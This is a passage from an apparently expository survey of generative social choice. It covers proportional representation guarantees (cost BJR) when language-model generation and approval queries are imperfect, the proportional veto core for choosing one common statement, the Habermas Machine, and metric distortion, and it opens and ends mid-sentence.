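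BJR can even exclude the slate with the highest welfare, because a group's claim under BJR depends on its size and whether its members agree, not on how much they would gain. Suppose 100 people choose ten statements. Ninety of them form nine groups of ten, and each group has a statement that its members value at 0.001 and nobody else values. Each of the other ten people has a favourite that they value at 1 and nobody else values. A slate of the ten favourites has a welfare of 10. But BJR requires a statement for each of the nine groups, which leaves room for only one favourite and reduces the welfare to 1.09.

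## Representative slates when generation and approval queries are imperfect

The proof that the greedy process satisfies BJR no longer works if a generative query returns the second-best text. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia allow limited errors in both generative and approval queries and derive how much these weaken the guarantee. The slate has a budget of B words, and the algorithm chooses the number of statements and the length of each.

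### Statements that cost their length

With n people and B words, each person controls B/n words. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, so a 32-word statement has to represent 16 people. In general, a statement α of c(α) words has to represent c(α)n/B people, rounded up.

Utilities are levels from 1 to r, and the examples below use six levels. The generative query used to take a number of people and look for the text with the highest utility that this many people reach. GEN(S, ℓ, x) now takes a utility level ℓ instead, and looks for the text of at most x words that the most people in S value at ℓ or more. These people are the text's supporters at level ℓ.

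Four parameters describe how wrong the answers can be:

- **β, approval error.** A discriminative query can be off by up to β levels. With β = 1, it may return 3, 4 or 5 for someone whose true utility is 4.
- **γ, share of achievable support.** If the best text has 30 supporters and γ = 0.8, the generated text has at least 24.
- **δ, utility error in generation.** The supporters of the generated text may value it up to δ levels less than requested. With δ = 1, a query for level 6 may return a text that its supporters value at 5.
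- **μ, length misjudgement.** With μ = 0.75, a query for up to 40 words only has to do as well as the best text of up to 30 words, as if the model thought a 30-word text had 40 words.

In one formula, the generated text ζ has at most x words and satisfies

$$\mathrm{sup}(\zeta,S,\ell-\delta)\ \ge\ \gamma\cdot\max_{c(\alpha)\le\lceil\mu x\rceil}\mathrm{sup}(\alpha,S,\ell)$$

where sup(α, S, ℓ) is the number of people in S who value α at ℓ or more. Perfect queries have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

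### Cost BJR

The guarantee needs two kinds of slack, b for utility and d for group size. A slate satisfies (b, d)-cost BJR if we can match every person i to a statement ω(i) on it so that no statement gets more people than its length pays for, and there is no group T, text α in the universe and level θ with

$$|T|\ge d\left\lceil\frac{c(\alpha)\,n}{B}\right\rceil,\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta-b\ \text{ for every } i\in T.$$

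This is the exact version when b = 0 and d = 1. A larger d protects fewer groups, and a larger b weakens the protection.

When texts count toward the slate's limit by length, a large group can claim a long text. In the earlier example with six people and four statements, three people with the same opinion could end up with a quarter of the slate. Under cost BJR, they can claim a text that fills half of it if all three value the longer text more.

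This can bring back a problem that the original axiom avoided. In the earlier example, two people each valued a specific statement at 3 and two bland ones at 2 each. If joining the bland statements produces one text worth 4 to both people, cost BJR rules out the pair of specific statements. Boehmer and colleagues prove more generally that if any two texts can be joined without losing utility or adding length, cost BJR implies extended justified representation, an axiom that adds up utilities over the slate. Utilities probably don't add up this way when they measure how well a text captures someone's view, since two vague sentences may capture it no better than one.

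### How the algorithm builds a slate

The algorithm starts with everybody, an empty slate and the highest utility level. At each level ℓ, it goes through a list of lengths from longest to shortest. For each length x that still fits the budget, it does the following:

1. It calls GEN on the remaining people with the limit x, at one or more utility levels.
2. For each text that GEN returns, it uses DISC to count the remaining people whose predicted utility is ℓ or more.
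3. It takes the text with the highest count. If there are enough of these people to pay for the text's length, it adds the text to the slate, matches it to the required number of people with the highest predicted utilities, and removes them.

After adding a text, it repeats the round with the people who are left. Otherwise it moves on to the next length, and after the shortest length it drops to the next level.

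The fast version calls GEN only at the current level. It also skips lengths that don't change how many people a text must represent. With 80 people and 160 words, it tries only even lengths from 2 to 160 words.

If γ is the only source of error, the fast version satisfies (0, 1/γ)-cost BJR. Suppose γ = 0.8 and 20 people all value some 32-word text at 5. Then at least one of them gets a statement worth 5 or more to them. If the algorithm finished level 5 without removing any of the 20, all of them would still be present in its last round for 32 words at that level, so GEN would have to return a text with at least 16 supporters. Sixteen supporters are enough for a 32-word text, so the algorithm would add a text and repeat the round, which contradicts this being the last round. Without the error, the same guarantee would hold for any 16 such people.

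### Why approval errors break the fast version

Suppose there are six texts of equal length, X1 to X6, and everyone values X1 at 1, X2 at 2 and so on. DISC estimates each utility one level too low, but never below 1.

At level 6, GEN returns X6, but DISC predicts a utility of 5, so the algorithm rejects it. At level 5, everyone supports both X5 and X6, so X5 is a correct answer. If GEN returns X5, DISC predicts 4 and the algorithm rejects X5 too. This continues down to level 1, where the algorithm accepts X1. Everyone ends up with the worst text, although GEN generated the best one in the first round and no prediction was off by more than one level.

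The version that makes more queries calls GEN at the current level and every higher one. At level 5, it therefore calls GEN at level 6 again, gets X6 with a predicted utility of 5, and accepts it. Reusing X6 from the first round would also have worked here. But once the algorithm has removed some people, a different text may be best for those who remain, so old drafts can't always replace new queries.

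The slower version also tries every length from 1 to B, because a model that misjudges length may miss a 32-word text when the limit is 32 words. With μ = 0.75, a limit of 42 words is enough, since 0.75 × 42 = 31.5, which rounds up to 32. But the proof doesn't seem to need every length. A 41-word text and a 42-word text both have to represent 21 people, so a query for 42 words can replace a query for 41, and the fast version's list already includes 42.

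With six levels, the slower version combines each level with all the levels above it, giving 21 pairs. For 160 lengths, it needs up to 3,360 generative queries, plus repeats after each addition. The fast version needs up to 480. If DISC rates each draft for up to 80 people, rating 3,360 drafts takes up to 268,800 discriminative queries.

### The guarantee with all four errors

The costlier version satisfies

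$$\left(2\beta+\delta,\ \frac{1}{\gamma\mu}\right)\text{-cost BJR.}$$

In the earlier example with 80 people and 160 words, perfect queries would protect any 16 people who agree on a 32-word text. With β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.75, the group needs 16/(0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 26.7 people, so at least 27.

Suppose 27 people all value a 32-word text at 6, and consider the last round at level 4 with a limit of 42 words. If the algorithm has not yet removed any of the 27, the costlier version's query for level 6 leads to the following chain:

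- The 32-word text is short enough to count despite the misjudged length, and it has at least 27 supporters.
- GEN must therefore return a text with at least 0.8 × 27 = 21.6 supporters, which means 22. They may value it at only 5, because δ = 1.
- DISC may underestimate these utilities by one level, but it still predicts at least 4 for all 22 people.
- The text has at most 42 words, so it needs 21 people. The algorithm has 22 and must add a text.

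As before, this contradicts the assumption that it was the last round. So the algorithm removes at least one of the 27 at level 4 or above. That person's predicted utility is at least 4, and the prediction is at most one level too high, so their true utility is at least 3.

Approval error therefore counts twice, because it can make the algorithm reject a good text at first and accept a worse one later. The table shows the effect of each error when the others are absent.

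| Error | People needed for a 32-word text | Utility slack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 |
| γ = 0.8 | 20 | 0 |
| μ = 0.75 | 22 | 0 |
| δ = 1 | 16 | 1 |
| β = 1 | 16 | 2 |
| All four | 27 | 3 |

A group now needs about a third of the population to claim a fifth of the words. The utility slack of three levels is the more serious loss, because it is half of the six-level scale. If a group values a text at 4, the theorem guarantees one of its members a utility of at least 1, which everyone gets anyway. Only groups that value a text at 5 or 6 get any protection, with one member guaranteed at least 2 or 3, respectively. On the scale that Boehmer and colleagues use for real people's opinions, 6 means a statement captures a person's view completely, and 3 means it captures most of the details but has omissions or contradictions.

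### What better algorithms can't avoid

Boehmer and colleagues prove that, for any β and δ, no algorithm can guarantee a utility slack below 2β + δ, even if γ = μ = 1 and all statements have the same length.

The construction for β = δ = 1 has 16 people and eight statements, so any two people deserve a statement. One hidden pair has a text that both value at 4, but because δ = 1, GEN may return texts that their supporters value at only 3. Everyone else values such a text at 1. DISC may return 2 in every case, since 2 is within one level of both 1 and 3, so the algorithm cannot tell the drafts apart. GEN also returns texts for the people outside the hidden pair unless the pair makes up more than half of the group in the query.

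To write for the pair, the algorithm would have to query exactly those two people, one of them alone, or the two with just one other person. Eight statements can't cover all 120 possible pairs this way, so some pair can end up with a utility of 1 even though a text exists that would give both a utility of 4. The difference of 3 equals the slack in the theorem.

The lower bound for γ and μ is close to the guarantee but doesn't match it. Suppose 100 people choose five statements of equal length and γ = 0.8. Whenever 20 people could agree on a text, GEN may return one that suits only 16 of them. Five such texts satisfy 80 people, and the other 20 may all like a text that GEN never returned. So no algorithm can protect every group of 20, while the theorem protects groups of 25. Length errors make the required group larger, because fewer statements fit on the slate if the good texts have 30 words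 but GEN returns only 40-word versions.

With k statements, no algorithm can guarantee a group-size factor of

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{k}{k\gamma+1}$$

or less. For γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.75, this is 1.33 with five statements and 1.57 with 20, compared with 1.67 in the guarantee.

When all statements have the same length, a small change closes the gap. The algorithm accepts a text with

$$\frac{n\gamma}{k\gamma+1}$$

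supporters instead of n/k, and removes that many people, rounded up. In the example, it accepts a text with 16 supporters instead of 20. After five texts, only 20 people are left, so any group of 21 or more must have lost a member along the way. The utility slack stays at 2β + δ. (The proposition as printed subtracts a small ε from the group-size factor, which the lower bound rules out. The proof works if ε is added instead.)

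With perfect queries, the same change protects any group of 17 out of 100 people, while BJR protects only groups of at least 20. But the algorithm must be given γ, the fraction of achievable support that GEN finds. If γ is set to 80% and GEN finds only 60%, then for a group of 20 the algorithm may require a text with 16 supporters when GEN finds only texts with 12.

### Simulated errors do less damage

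Boehmer and colleagues also tested the algorithms in a small artificial world where they could compute the correct answer to every query. The world has five issues, each with five ordered positions, and a statement takes a position on one or more issues. Its length is the number of issues it covers. Sixty people have random positions on all five issues, and the budget is 15, so a statement on one issue must represent four people and a statement on all five must represent 20. For each issue a statement covers, a person gets utility of 2.5 minus the distance between their position and the statement's, for a maximum total of 12.5.

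In the main simulations, DISC returned the true utility plus a random whole number between −β and β. GEN returned a random text from those that met the error bounds. Besides the fast and slower versions, Boehmer and colleagues tested one that adds only statements that each cover all five issues. The table shows averages over 100 random populations.

| β and δ | γ and μ | Average utility: five issues only / fast / costlier | Slates out of 100 that violate exact cost BJR |
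|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.56 / 4.49 / 4.49 | 31 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.36 / 3.86 / 4.26 | 98 / 65 / 45 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.96 / 3.15 / 3.44 | 99 / 98 / 100 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 2.79 / 2.62 / 2.95 | 99 / 100 / 100 |

Even moderate errors often broke exact cost BJR, but the violations were much smaller than the theorem allows. In the second row, the theorem allows a utility slack of 3 and a group-size factor of 1.38, and the costlier version kept 95% of its average utility.

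With perfect queries, the version with the highest average utility violated cost BJR in 31 of 100 cases.

Boehmer and colleagues also tested more severe errors, with DISC always off by the full β in a random direction and GEN choosing from the worst texts that the error bounds allow. With β = δ = 3 and γ = μ = 0.55, average utility fell to 0.88 for the fast version but only to 2.46 for the version that makes more queries. The extra queries seem to help most when the errors are severe.

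These results are encouraging, but two features of the simulation favor the algorithms. People's positions are independent, so there are no large blocs that agree on everything and could easily lose out. The errors for different people are also independent, so they partly cancel out when the algorithm counts supporters. In the example with X1 to X6, the fast version failed because DISC underestimated everyone at once, which a real model could do if it misread the tone of a text.

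### Can anyone verify the error bounds?

In their conference slides, Boehmer and colleagues write that "establishing trust in the queries is sufficient for trust in the whole process". This follows from the theorem if trust means knowing the values of all four parameters. But these values must hold for every query in the run, and finding them is a different problem for each kind of query.

The proof uses only predictions that the algorithm actually makes, so β has to cover at most 80 people and a few thousand drafts, and the universe's size is not the main obstacle. If researchers compare 300 predictions with people's own ratings and find no error above one level, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of predictions have such an error, provided that the 300 texts resemble the ones in the run.

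Even a 1% error rate is not the same as β = 1. If DISC is never off by more than one level for at least 77 of the 80 people, a similar argument protects groups of 33 instead of 27. But with 3,360 drafts and independent errors at a rate of 1%, DISC would be badly wrong about nearly everybody at least once. A useful theorem for real models would probably have to limit how many people DISC misjudges on each text, and no such theorem seems to exist yet.

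An easy check after the run is to ask each of the 80 people to rate the statement that the algorithm matched to them. These ratings would show how satisfied people are with the slate, but not whether an unwritten text would have suited some group much better.

That question depends on γ, δ and μ, and here the universe does matter. Researchers can show that γ is low by finding a better text. For example, if GEN returns a text with 20 supporters and somebody writes an equally short one with 30, then γ was at most two-thirds for that query (assuming δ = 0 and μ = 1). But a failed search for a better text proves little, because even a 50-word limit could allow around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts. No finite test of a black-box generator can establish a lower bound on γ for all of them without further assumptions about the generator or people's preferences.

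Sampling people imposes a related limit, even if every approval is correct. In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Kehne (2026) studies how many randomly chosen voters must submit complete ballots for a rule to find a slate that satisfies justified representation for the whole population. For a slate of k statements chosen from m candidates, the best known rule needs on the order of k⁴ log m ballots, ignoring smaller factors, and Kehne proves that some dependence on log m is unavoidable. So, without more structure, no fixed number of ballots is enough for an infinite universe of statements.

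Ignoring constants, k⁴ log m for five statements is about 5,800 with 10,000 texts and about 430,000 with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts. Allowing slack in group size reduces k⁴ to k². Kehne also finds that real approval ballots from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, need fewer samples than the worst case. But if the rule must protect every group larger than n/(k + 1), as the modified algorithm does with perfect queries, no number of sampled ballots is enough in general.

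Verification is easier if the guarantee compares a text only with what a particular generator tends to write. Even then, Chooi and colleagues find that producing a good common statement can take far fewer generative queries than identifying one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries is of order 1/ε for producing and 1/ε² for identifying, where ε is the tolerance in their guarantee. For ε = 0.05, these terms are 20 and 400.

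### Errors in simulated people

Kraiczy and colleagues' method for selecting simulated people has a similar problem. To save time, it predicts a vector for each simulated person's response, uses these vectors to pick k people, and generates only those k responses in full.

There are two errors, which both have the form of an angle between vectors. The *fidelity gap* φ is the largest angle between any person's ideal response and their simulation's response. The *prediction error* η is the largest angle between any predicted vector and the vector of the response that the simulation would actually write. If every member of a large enough group would get a reward of cos x from some response, the method guarantees at least one member a reward of

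$$\cos(x+2\varphi+4\eta)$$

as long as the total angle is at most 180°. Small errors add up quickly. For a response with a reward of 0.98, x is about 11.5°. With φ = 10° and η = 5°, the guaranteed reward is 0.62, even though every simulation gives its own person at least 0.985 out of 1.

Developers can measure η for any prompt by generating all the simulated responses and comparing them with the predictions. They can't measure φ this way, because it depends on what the real people would want. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore treat the simulated responses as people's true preferences in their experiments, which sets φ to zero. For political questions and personal advice, their method produced proportional slates more often than random selection or a standard clustering method, though less often as the slates got longer. These results are evidence about prediction error and don't show that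 the slates represent real people.

### Finding a slate through objections

A group could publish a slate and let people object to it, instead of verifying the generator. *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (Connor, 2026) studies this kind of query. An algorithm proposes a complete slate of k candidates without seeing anyone's approvals. An oracle then either accepts the slate or returns a violation, consisting of an omitted candidate, the group that approves it, and the number of places that group can claim. In a more private version, the oracle returns only the candidate.

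The simplest objection comes from a group of at least n/k people who all approve an omitted text and none of the texts on the slate. If the algorithm adds that text and keeps it on every later slate, everyone in the group will always have a text they approve, so none of them can take part in another objection of this kind. With 100 people and a slate of five texts, each objection requires at least 20 people who haven't objected before, so there can be at most five. This argument doesn't depend on the number of possible texts, so it also works when that number is infinite.

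Connor proves the same limit of k rejections for a stronger axiom, under which a group that can claim several places must together approve at least that many candidates on the slate. No algorithm can guarantee fewer. A stricter axiom requires a single member of the group to approve that many candidates, and the algorithm must then sometimes drop a candidate it has added. Suppose two people choose two texts. Each has a favourite that only they approve, and both approve a third text, c. A slate of the two favourites fails the axiom, because the pair can claim two places and both approve c, but each approves only one text on the slate. The algorithm must drop one of the favourites to make room for c. For this axiom, Connor's bound for five places is 57 rejections when the oracle returns full information, and it still doesn't depend on the number of people or candidates.

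Objections could make up for an imperfect generator, because a group that GEN missed could write its own text and confirm that its members approve it. γ would then no longer matter, and neither would β if the members answered for themselves. However, Connor's model has a finite list of candidates with yes-or-no approvals and doesn't cover different lengths or utility levels. It also assumes that the oracle finds a violation whenever one exists. Real people may not know who shares their view, and a slate may draw no objections because nobody has yet thought of the text a group would prefer.

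## Choosing one common statement from random samples

A group that feels left out of a slate of statements can ask for one of its own. If everybody has to share one statement, such a group can only ask the others not to choose one that it strongly dislikes. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a whole group, does not guarantee that such a statement will be avoided. Chooi and colleagues propose a selection method that does, but it may leave the majority much worse off.

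### How the Habermas Machine chooses

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with more than 5,000 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system keeps the winner under the Schulze voting rule. It runs this process four times, the members rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one. The members then criticise that statement in writing, and the system drafts new statements that take the criticism into account.

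The Schulze rule elects the statement that beats every other statement by a majority, if one exists. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule compares chains of majority wins, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win.

In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as a mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, although the human mediators were not professionals and had only brief training. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Opinions also moved closer together, as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points on average. The gap did not change when people only read each other's opinions. A sample of 200 people who matched the UK population showed a similar shift.

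Using embeddings, Tessler and colleagues estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which was also the average size of the minority. Their estimated weight rose to 36% in the revised statements.

Chooi and colleagues object that these are averages and that the Schulze rule is majoritarian. If three of five members rank a statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last of the 16. This can happen in some discussions even when the averages are good.

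### A veto in proportion to size

Their alternative is the *proportional veto core*, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with 40% of the people can block a text if all its members prefer more than 60% of the alternatives to it. In general, the group's share of the people and the share of alternatives that its members all prefer must add up to more than 100%. The core consists of the texts that nobody can block, and with a finite list there is always at least one. With five people and 16 texts, the rule works out as follows:

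| Members who object together | Texts they must all prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |

The two dissenters in the example both prefer 15 texts to the Schulze winner, so they can block it. Even one member can block any of the three texts they like least.

But the 16 texts are a random sample, and another sample might give the dissenters more or less to agree on. Chooi and colleagues therefore define blocking relative to everything the generator might write. Let μ(S) be the probability that the generator's next draft belongs to the set S. With n people, a group T can ε-block text a if there is a set S of texts that every member of T prefers to a, and

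$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon.$$

The ε-proportional veto core contains every text that no group can ε-block. A larger ε makes blocking harder. With ε = 0.1, a group of 30% must agree on more than 80% of the generator's output to block a text, instead of more than 70%, and a group of 10% or less can't block anything.

Some slack ε is necessary when the universe is infinite. Suppose a generator writes text 1 half the time, text 2 a quarter of the time, text 3 an eighth of the time and so on, and everyone prefers texts with higher numbers. With ε = 0, the whole population can block any text, because the generator always has some chance, however small, of writing a better one.

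The *critical ε* of a text is the smallest ε at which nobody can block it. A low value means the text is good common ground by this standard.

### Why good texts are common

Texts in the core make up at least a share ε of the generator's output. To see why, suppose ε = 0.1 and there are 100 people. Each person in turn removes 0.9% of the original output, choosing the texts they like least among those left. Together they remove 90%, leaving 10%.

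Now suppose 30 people could block one of the remaining texts, a. They would all have to prefer more than 80% of the output to a, leaving less than 20% that at least one of them doesn't prefer to a. Because a was available throughout, each of them struck only texts they liked no more than a. The texts they struck must therefore make up less than 20% of the output. But together they struck 27%, so they can't block a. The same argument works for a group of any size.

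Each draft therefore has at least a 10% chance of being in the core. With about 30 drafts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the core. With the 16 drafts in one run of the Habermas Machine, the chance is at least 81%.

### Why it is harder to identify one

A procedure also has to find the good text among the drafts. The algorithm of Chooi and colleagues is simple:

1. Draw τ drafts from the generator.
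2. Pick a person at random, who strikes the draft they like least among those left.
3. Repeat the second step until one draft remains.

For a failure probability δ, the number of drafts is

$$\tau=\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right).$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 10,800 drafts and almost as many strikes. The number doesn't depend on the size of the population or on the generator. The counting argument above shows that the last draft is in the core of the sampled drafts and voters. The sample only has to be accurate enough to show, for each bad draft in it, one group that can block it. It doesn't have to represent every possible group accurately, which would take far more data.

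A generator that writes only two texts, X and Y, each preferred by half the people, shows why identifying a good text is harder than generating one. If the generator writes X slightly more than 60% of the time, the people who prefer X can 0.1-block Y, and the reverse holds if it writes Y that often. Ten drafts almost certainly include both texts, but identifying the good one requires working out which text the generator writes more often. For 95% confidence, that takes about 65 drafts when ε = 0.1 and about 6,800 when ε = 0.01. Chooi and colleagues use a pair of generators like this to prove that every algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² drafts in the worst case. A similar pair of populations, one slightly preferring X and the other Y, gives the same lower bound for the number of questions to voters.

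Asking a person to find the worst of 10,000 texts is unreasonable. The algorithm can instead have them compare two texts at a time, carrying the less-liked one forward to the next comparison. Each comparison is easy, but the method requires a huge number of them.

| ε | Drafts that contain a good text | Drafts the algorithm draws | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 2,390 | 2.9 million |
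| 0.1 | 30 | 10,800 | 58 million |
| 0.05 | 60 | 47,900 | 1.1 billion |

(All rows allow a 5% chance of failure.) Choosing the comparisons more cleverly does not reduce the number needed in the worst case. Chooi and colleagues prove that with n voters and n + 1 texts, finding a member of the core can take n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is exactly the number this procedure uses. A method that uses fewer comparisons would have to avoid computing the core of the sample. The constants in τ are probably pessimistic, since the two-text example needs only 65 drafts and the formula gives 10,800.

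### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested much smaller samples. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote one statement for each of them and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 random people's rankings of 20 random statements. The table shows the critical ε of the winners, measured against all 100 people and statements.

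| Rule | Abortion, mean | Abortion, 99th percentile | Environment, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule that picks from the sample's core | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Borda count | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.001 |
| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.143 | 0.003 |
| Plurality | 0.087 | 0.334 | 0.014 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.310 | 0.011 |

Twenty drafts were enough for the veto rule to do very well. The Schulze rule did about ten times worse on abortion, but its average was still low, and most of its winners were good common ground. Chooi and colleagues' objection concerns the rare bad cases, where the difference is substantial. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. The rules came out in the same order on several sets of real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine study.

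The simulated test may have been too easy. The prompt asked every simulated person for a "bridging statement" that finds common ground, so extreme texts were rare from the start. The same model also wrote and judged the statements.

In another test, a language model wrote a new statement instead of choosing one. This worked fairly well for the mixed population but badly for an all-conservative one on abortion:

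| Mean critical ε on abortion | Mixed voters | Conservative voters | Progressive voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule that picks from the sample's core | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 | 0.019 |
| Model reads the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 | 0.010 |
| Model also sees the 20 voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.006 |
| Model reads descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.006 |

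A critical ε of 0.278 could mean that all the conservatives preferred the same 28% of the statements to the model's text, or that 80% of them preferred the same 48%. Giving the model descriptions of the voters helped more than giving it their rankings, but even with the descriptions it did far worse than the veto rule. The problem was much smaller on the other topics. On healthcare, a model given only the topic scored 0.005 with conservative voters. Chooi and colleagues also report that the model sometimes did worse than a random statement, but that comparison is questionable because one of their two random baselines has identical values for conservatives and progressives on all six topics.

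In this setup, each simulated voter contributed one statement, so the distribution matched the voters even when the model that wrote the new text did not. These experiments don't show what happens when the distribution is skewed.

### Good common ground can have high distortion

This example, which is not from the literature, shows what can go wrong. Of 100 people, 90 are at position a and ten are at position b, a distance of 1 away. The generator writes a text at position b with probability 0.95 and at position a with probability 0.05. Let ε = 0.04.

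The ten people at b can block a text at a if they all prefer more than 94% of the output to that text. They all prefer the 95% at b, so every text at a is outside the core. The 90 people at a would all need to prefer more than 14% of the output to the texts at b to block them, but only 5% is at a. The core is never empty for positive ε, so it consists of texts at b.

The total distance from the 100 people is 90 for a text at b and 10 for a text at a, so the selected text's total distance is nine times that of the best text. The entire difference is selection loss, because the pool contains plenty of texts at a. The Schulze rule would have chosen one of them, since 90% of the people prefer them.

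The ratio can be much higher. If one person in 100 is at b and the generator produces texts at b 99.5% of the time, the ratio is 99 for small enough ε. The proportional veto core therefore has no constant bound on metric distortion that holds for all generators.

When ε is 0.05 or more, the ten people can no longer block texts at a, so the guarantee permits texts at both a and b. The algorithm would still choose one at b. For ε = 0.1, it draws about 540 texts at a, and the people at b make about 1,080 strikes, more than enough to remove all the texts at a. As an alternative, Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the unblocked text with the highest Borda score, which here would be one at a. A larger ε protects minorities less but leaves more freedom to choose a text for its welfare.

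### Should near-duplicates count?

The 95% of texts at b may be little more than paraphrases of one text. The two approaches differ on whether these texts should count separately.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule partly because it is *clone-proof*, meaning that if voters treat several texts as interchangeable, adding more copies doesn't change which kind of text wins. This matters when a generator repeats itself, because repetition alone isn't evidence that people like a text.

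Chooi and colleagues argue that how often a model produces a statement can be useful information. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one text that insults a minority. Voters find the summaries interchangeable, and 51% slightly prefer the insult. A clone-proof rule treats this as a choice between two texts, so the insult wins. The insulted people all prefer the other 99% of the output, so under the proportional veto core with ε = 0.1, they can block the insult if they make up more than 11% of voters. Chooi and colleagues add that clone-proofness is brittle because it covers only texts that every voter ranks next to each other, and the Schulze rule can behave differently with texts that are almost clones.

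In both examples, a small group blocks a text that the majority prefers, because the generator rarely writes such texts. In one case the text is an insult and the veto seems right, while in the other it is what 90% of the people want. The definition can't distinguish the two cases because it uses rankings and frequencies but not how much anyone stands to lose. Adding paraphrases of a text increases their combined blocking power in the veto core only if it increases their total probability. If a generator splits one text into ten versions with the same total probability, the ten together have the same blocking power as the original.

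### Weighting texts by first choices

Every text in the veto core has a metric distortion of at most 3 if texts are weighted by the share of people who rank them first instead of by the generator's probabilities. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) allows any weights that add up to 1. A group can block a text if the texts that all its members prefer to it have a combined weight of more than 1 minus the group's share of the population. Equal weights give Moulin's core, and the generator's probabilities give the core of Chooi and colleagues with ε = 0.

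In the example with 90 people at a, the texts at a now have a combined weight of 0.9. The 90 people can block every text at b, since 0.9 is more than 0.1, and the ten people can no longer block every text at a. Adding more copies of b makes no difference, because the same ten first choices are just split among more texts.

The bound of 3 holds because, under the core condition, each person i can be paired with a person j so that i likes the winner at least as much as j's favourite. The derivation for Plurality Veto then applies unchanged, so the winner's social cost is at most 2 + ρ times that of the best text in the universe, where ρ is the coverage loss. The guarantee is much worse with equal weights, as in Moulin's core. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) gives a tight bound of 2m − 1 for that core with m texts, which is 31 for 16 texts and more than 21,000 for 10,800.

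However, first-choice weights bring back the problem with the insult. The 51% who prefer it give it a weight of 0.51, so the other 49% can't block it. Kizilkaya and Kempe study a range of rules between the two extremes. Each person gives one point to each of their k favourite texts and then gets k vetoes. A veto takes one point from the person's least favourite remaining text, and a text with no points left is eliminated when someone tries to veto it. With k = 1 the rule is essentially Plurality Veto, and with k = m it selects from Moulin's core.

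For k below m, the distortion is at most 2k + 1. A group can always exclude a text that all its members rank last if it has more than 1/(k + 1) of the people. If a share t ranks the text last, at most 1 − t can give it a point, so its weight is at most (1 − t)/k, and the group can block it if t is larger than that. With 16 texts, the options look like this:

| k | Distortion bound | Share that can exclude its last choice | In a group of five |
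|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | more than 50% | 3 people |
| 2 | 5 | more than 33% | 2 people |
| 5 | 11 | more than 17% | 1 person |
| 16 | 31 | more than 6% | 1 person |

For the Habermas Machine, k = 2 looks like a sensible compromise. The two dissenters could exclude the statement they both rank last, and the distortion bound would rise only from 3 to 5. Protecting a minority of 12% from the insulting text would require k = 8, which would raise the bound to 17.

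### Who should choose the distribution?

If the generator's probabilities are used as the weights, whoever writes the prompt can change the result even if everyone's preferences stay the same. In the example with a and b, suppose a new prompt lowers the share of texts at b from 95% to 85%. The ten people at b can then no longer block the texts at a, and with ε = 0.04 the other 90 can block every text at b, so the winner changes from b to a.

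Chooi and colleagues discuss several distributions that voters might accept. The statements could come from a base model, which hasn't been further trained to be a helpful assistant and may be more politically moderate, or from a model fine-tuned for the purpose. Another option, used in their experiments, is to pick a random voter each time and have the model write from that person's perspective.

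A text's probability can also be made proportional to its total utility. Blocking a popular text then takes a larger group. If more than half the people rank a text first, by a margin of at least ε, and it has more than half of all the utility, it is the only text in the core. But anyone who knew these totals could choose the text with the highest welfare, so this is more a way to interpret the core than a practical method.

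The case for drawing the candidate texts from the voters is strongest. If everyone contributes their ideal text and then votes on all of them, each text is one person's first choice. Equal weights and first-choice weights therefore coincide, and Moulin's core has a distortion of at most 3 instead of 2m − 1. Since everyone's favourite is in the pool, the winner's total distance from the voters is at most twice that of the best text in the universe. The same rule then provides both the minority veto and the distortion bound.

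A model that writes on people's behalf only approximates this. It may write the same cautious paragraph for people who disagree, and instructing it to write "bridging" statements makes this more likely. The organisers could check by asking a random sample of participants which draft they like best. If 95% of the drafts express a view that only 10% of people rank first, the generator is a poor basis for deciding who gets a veto.

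## Errors in predicted approval, and what a wider search does to them

With a large pool of drafts, a model has to predict most of the rankings, ratings or approvals that a voting rule needs. The guarantees so far, apart from those for slates with imperfect queries, mostly assume that these predictions are right. If the predictions are wrong, the group may choose a text that people like much less than the model predicted, and a larger pool makes this more likely.

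### What a bounded error costs

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a text's welfare is its average utility across the group. A model predicts this average for every text in the pool, always to within β of the truth, and the procedure picks the text with the highest prediction. If the best text in the pool has an average utility of u, its prediction is at least u − β. The selected text's prediction is at least as high, so its true average is at least u − 2β. The distortion is therefore at most

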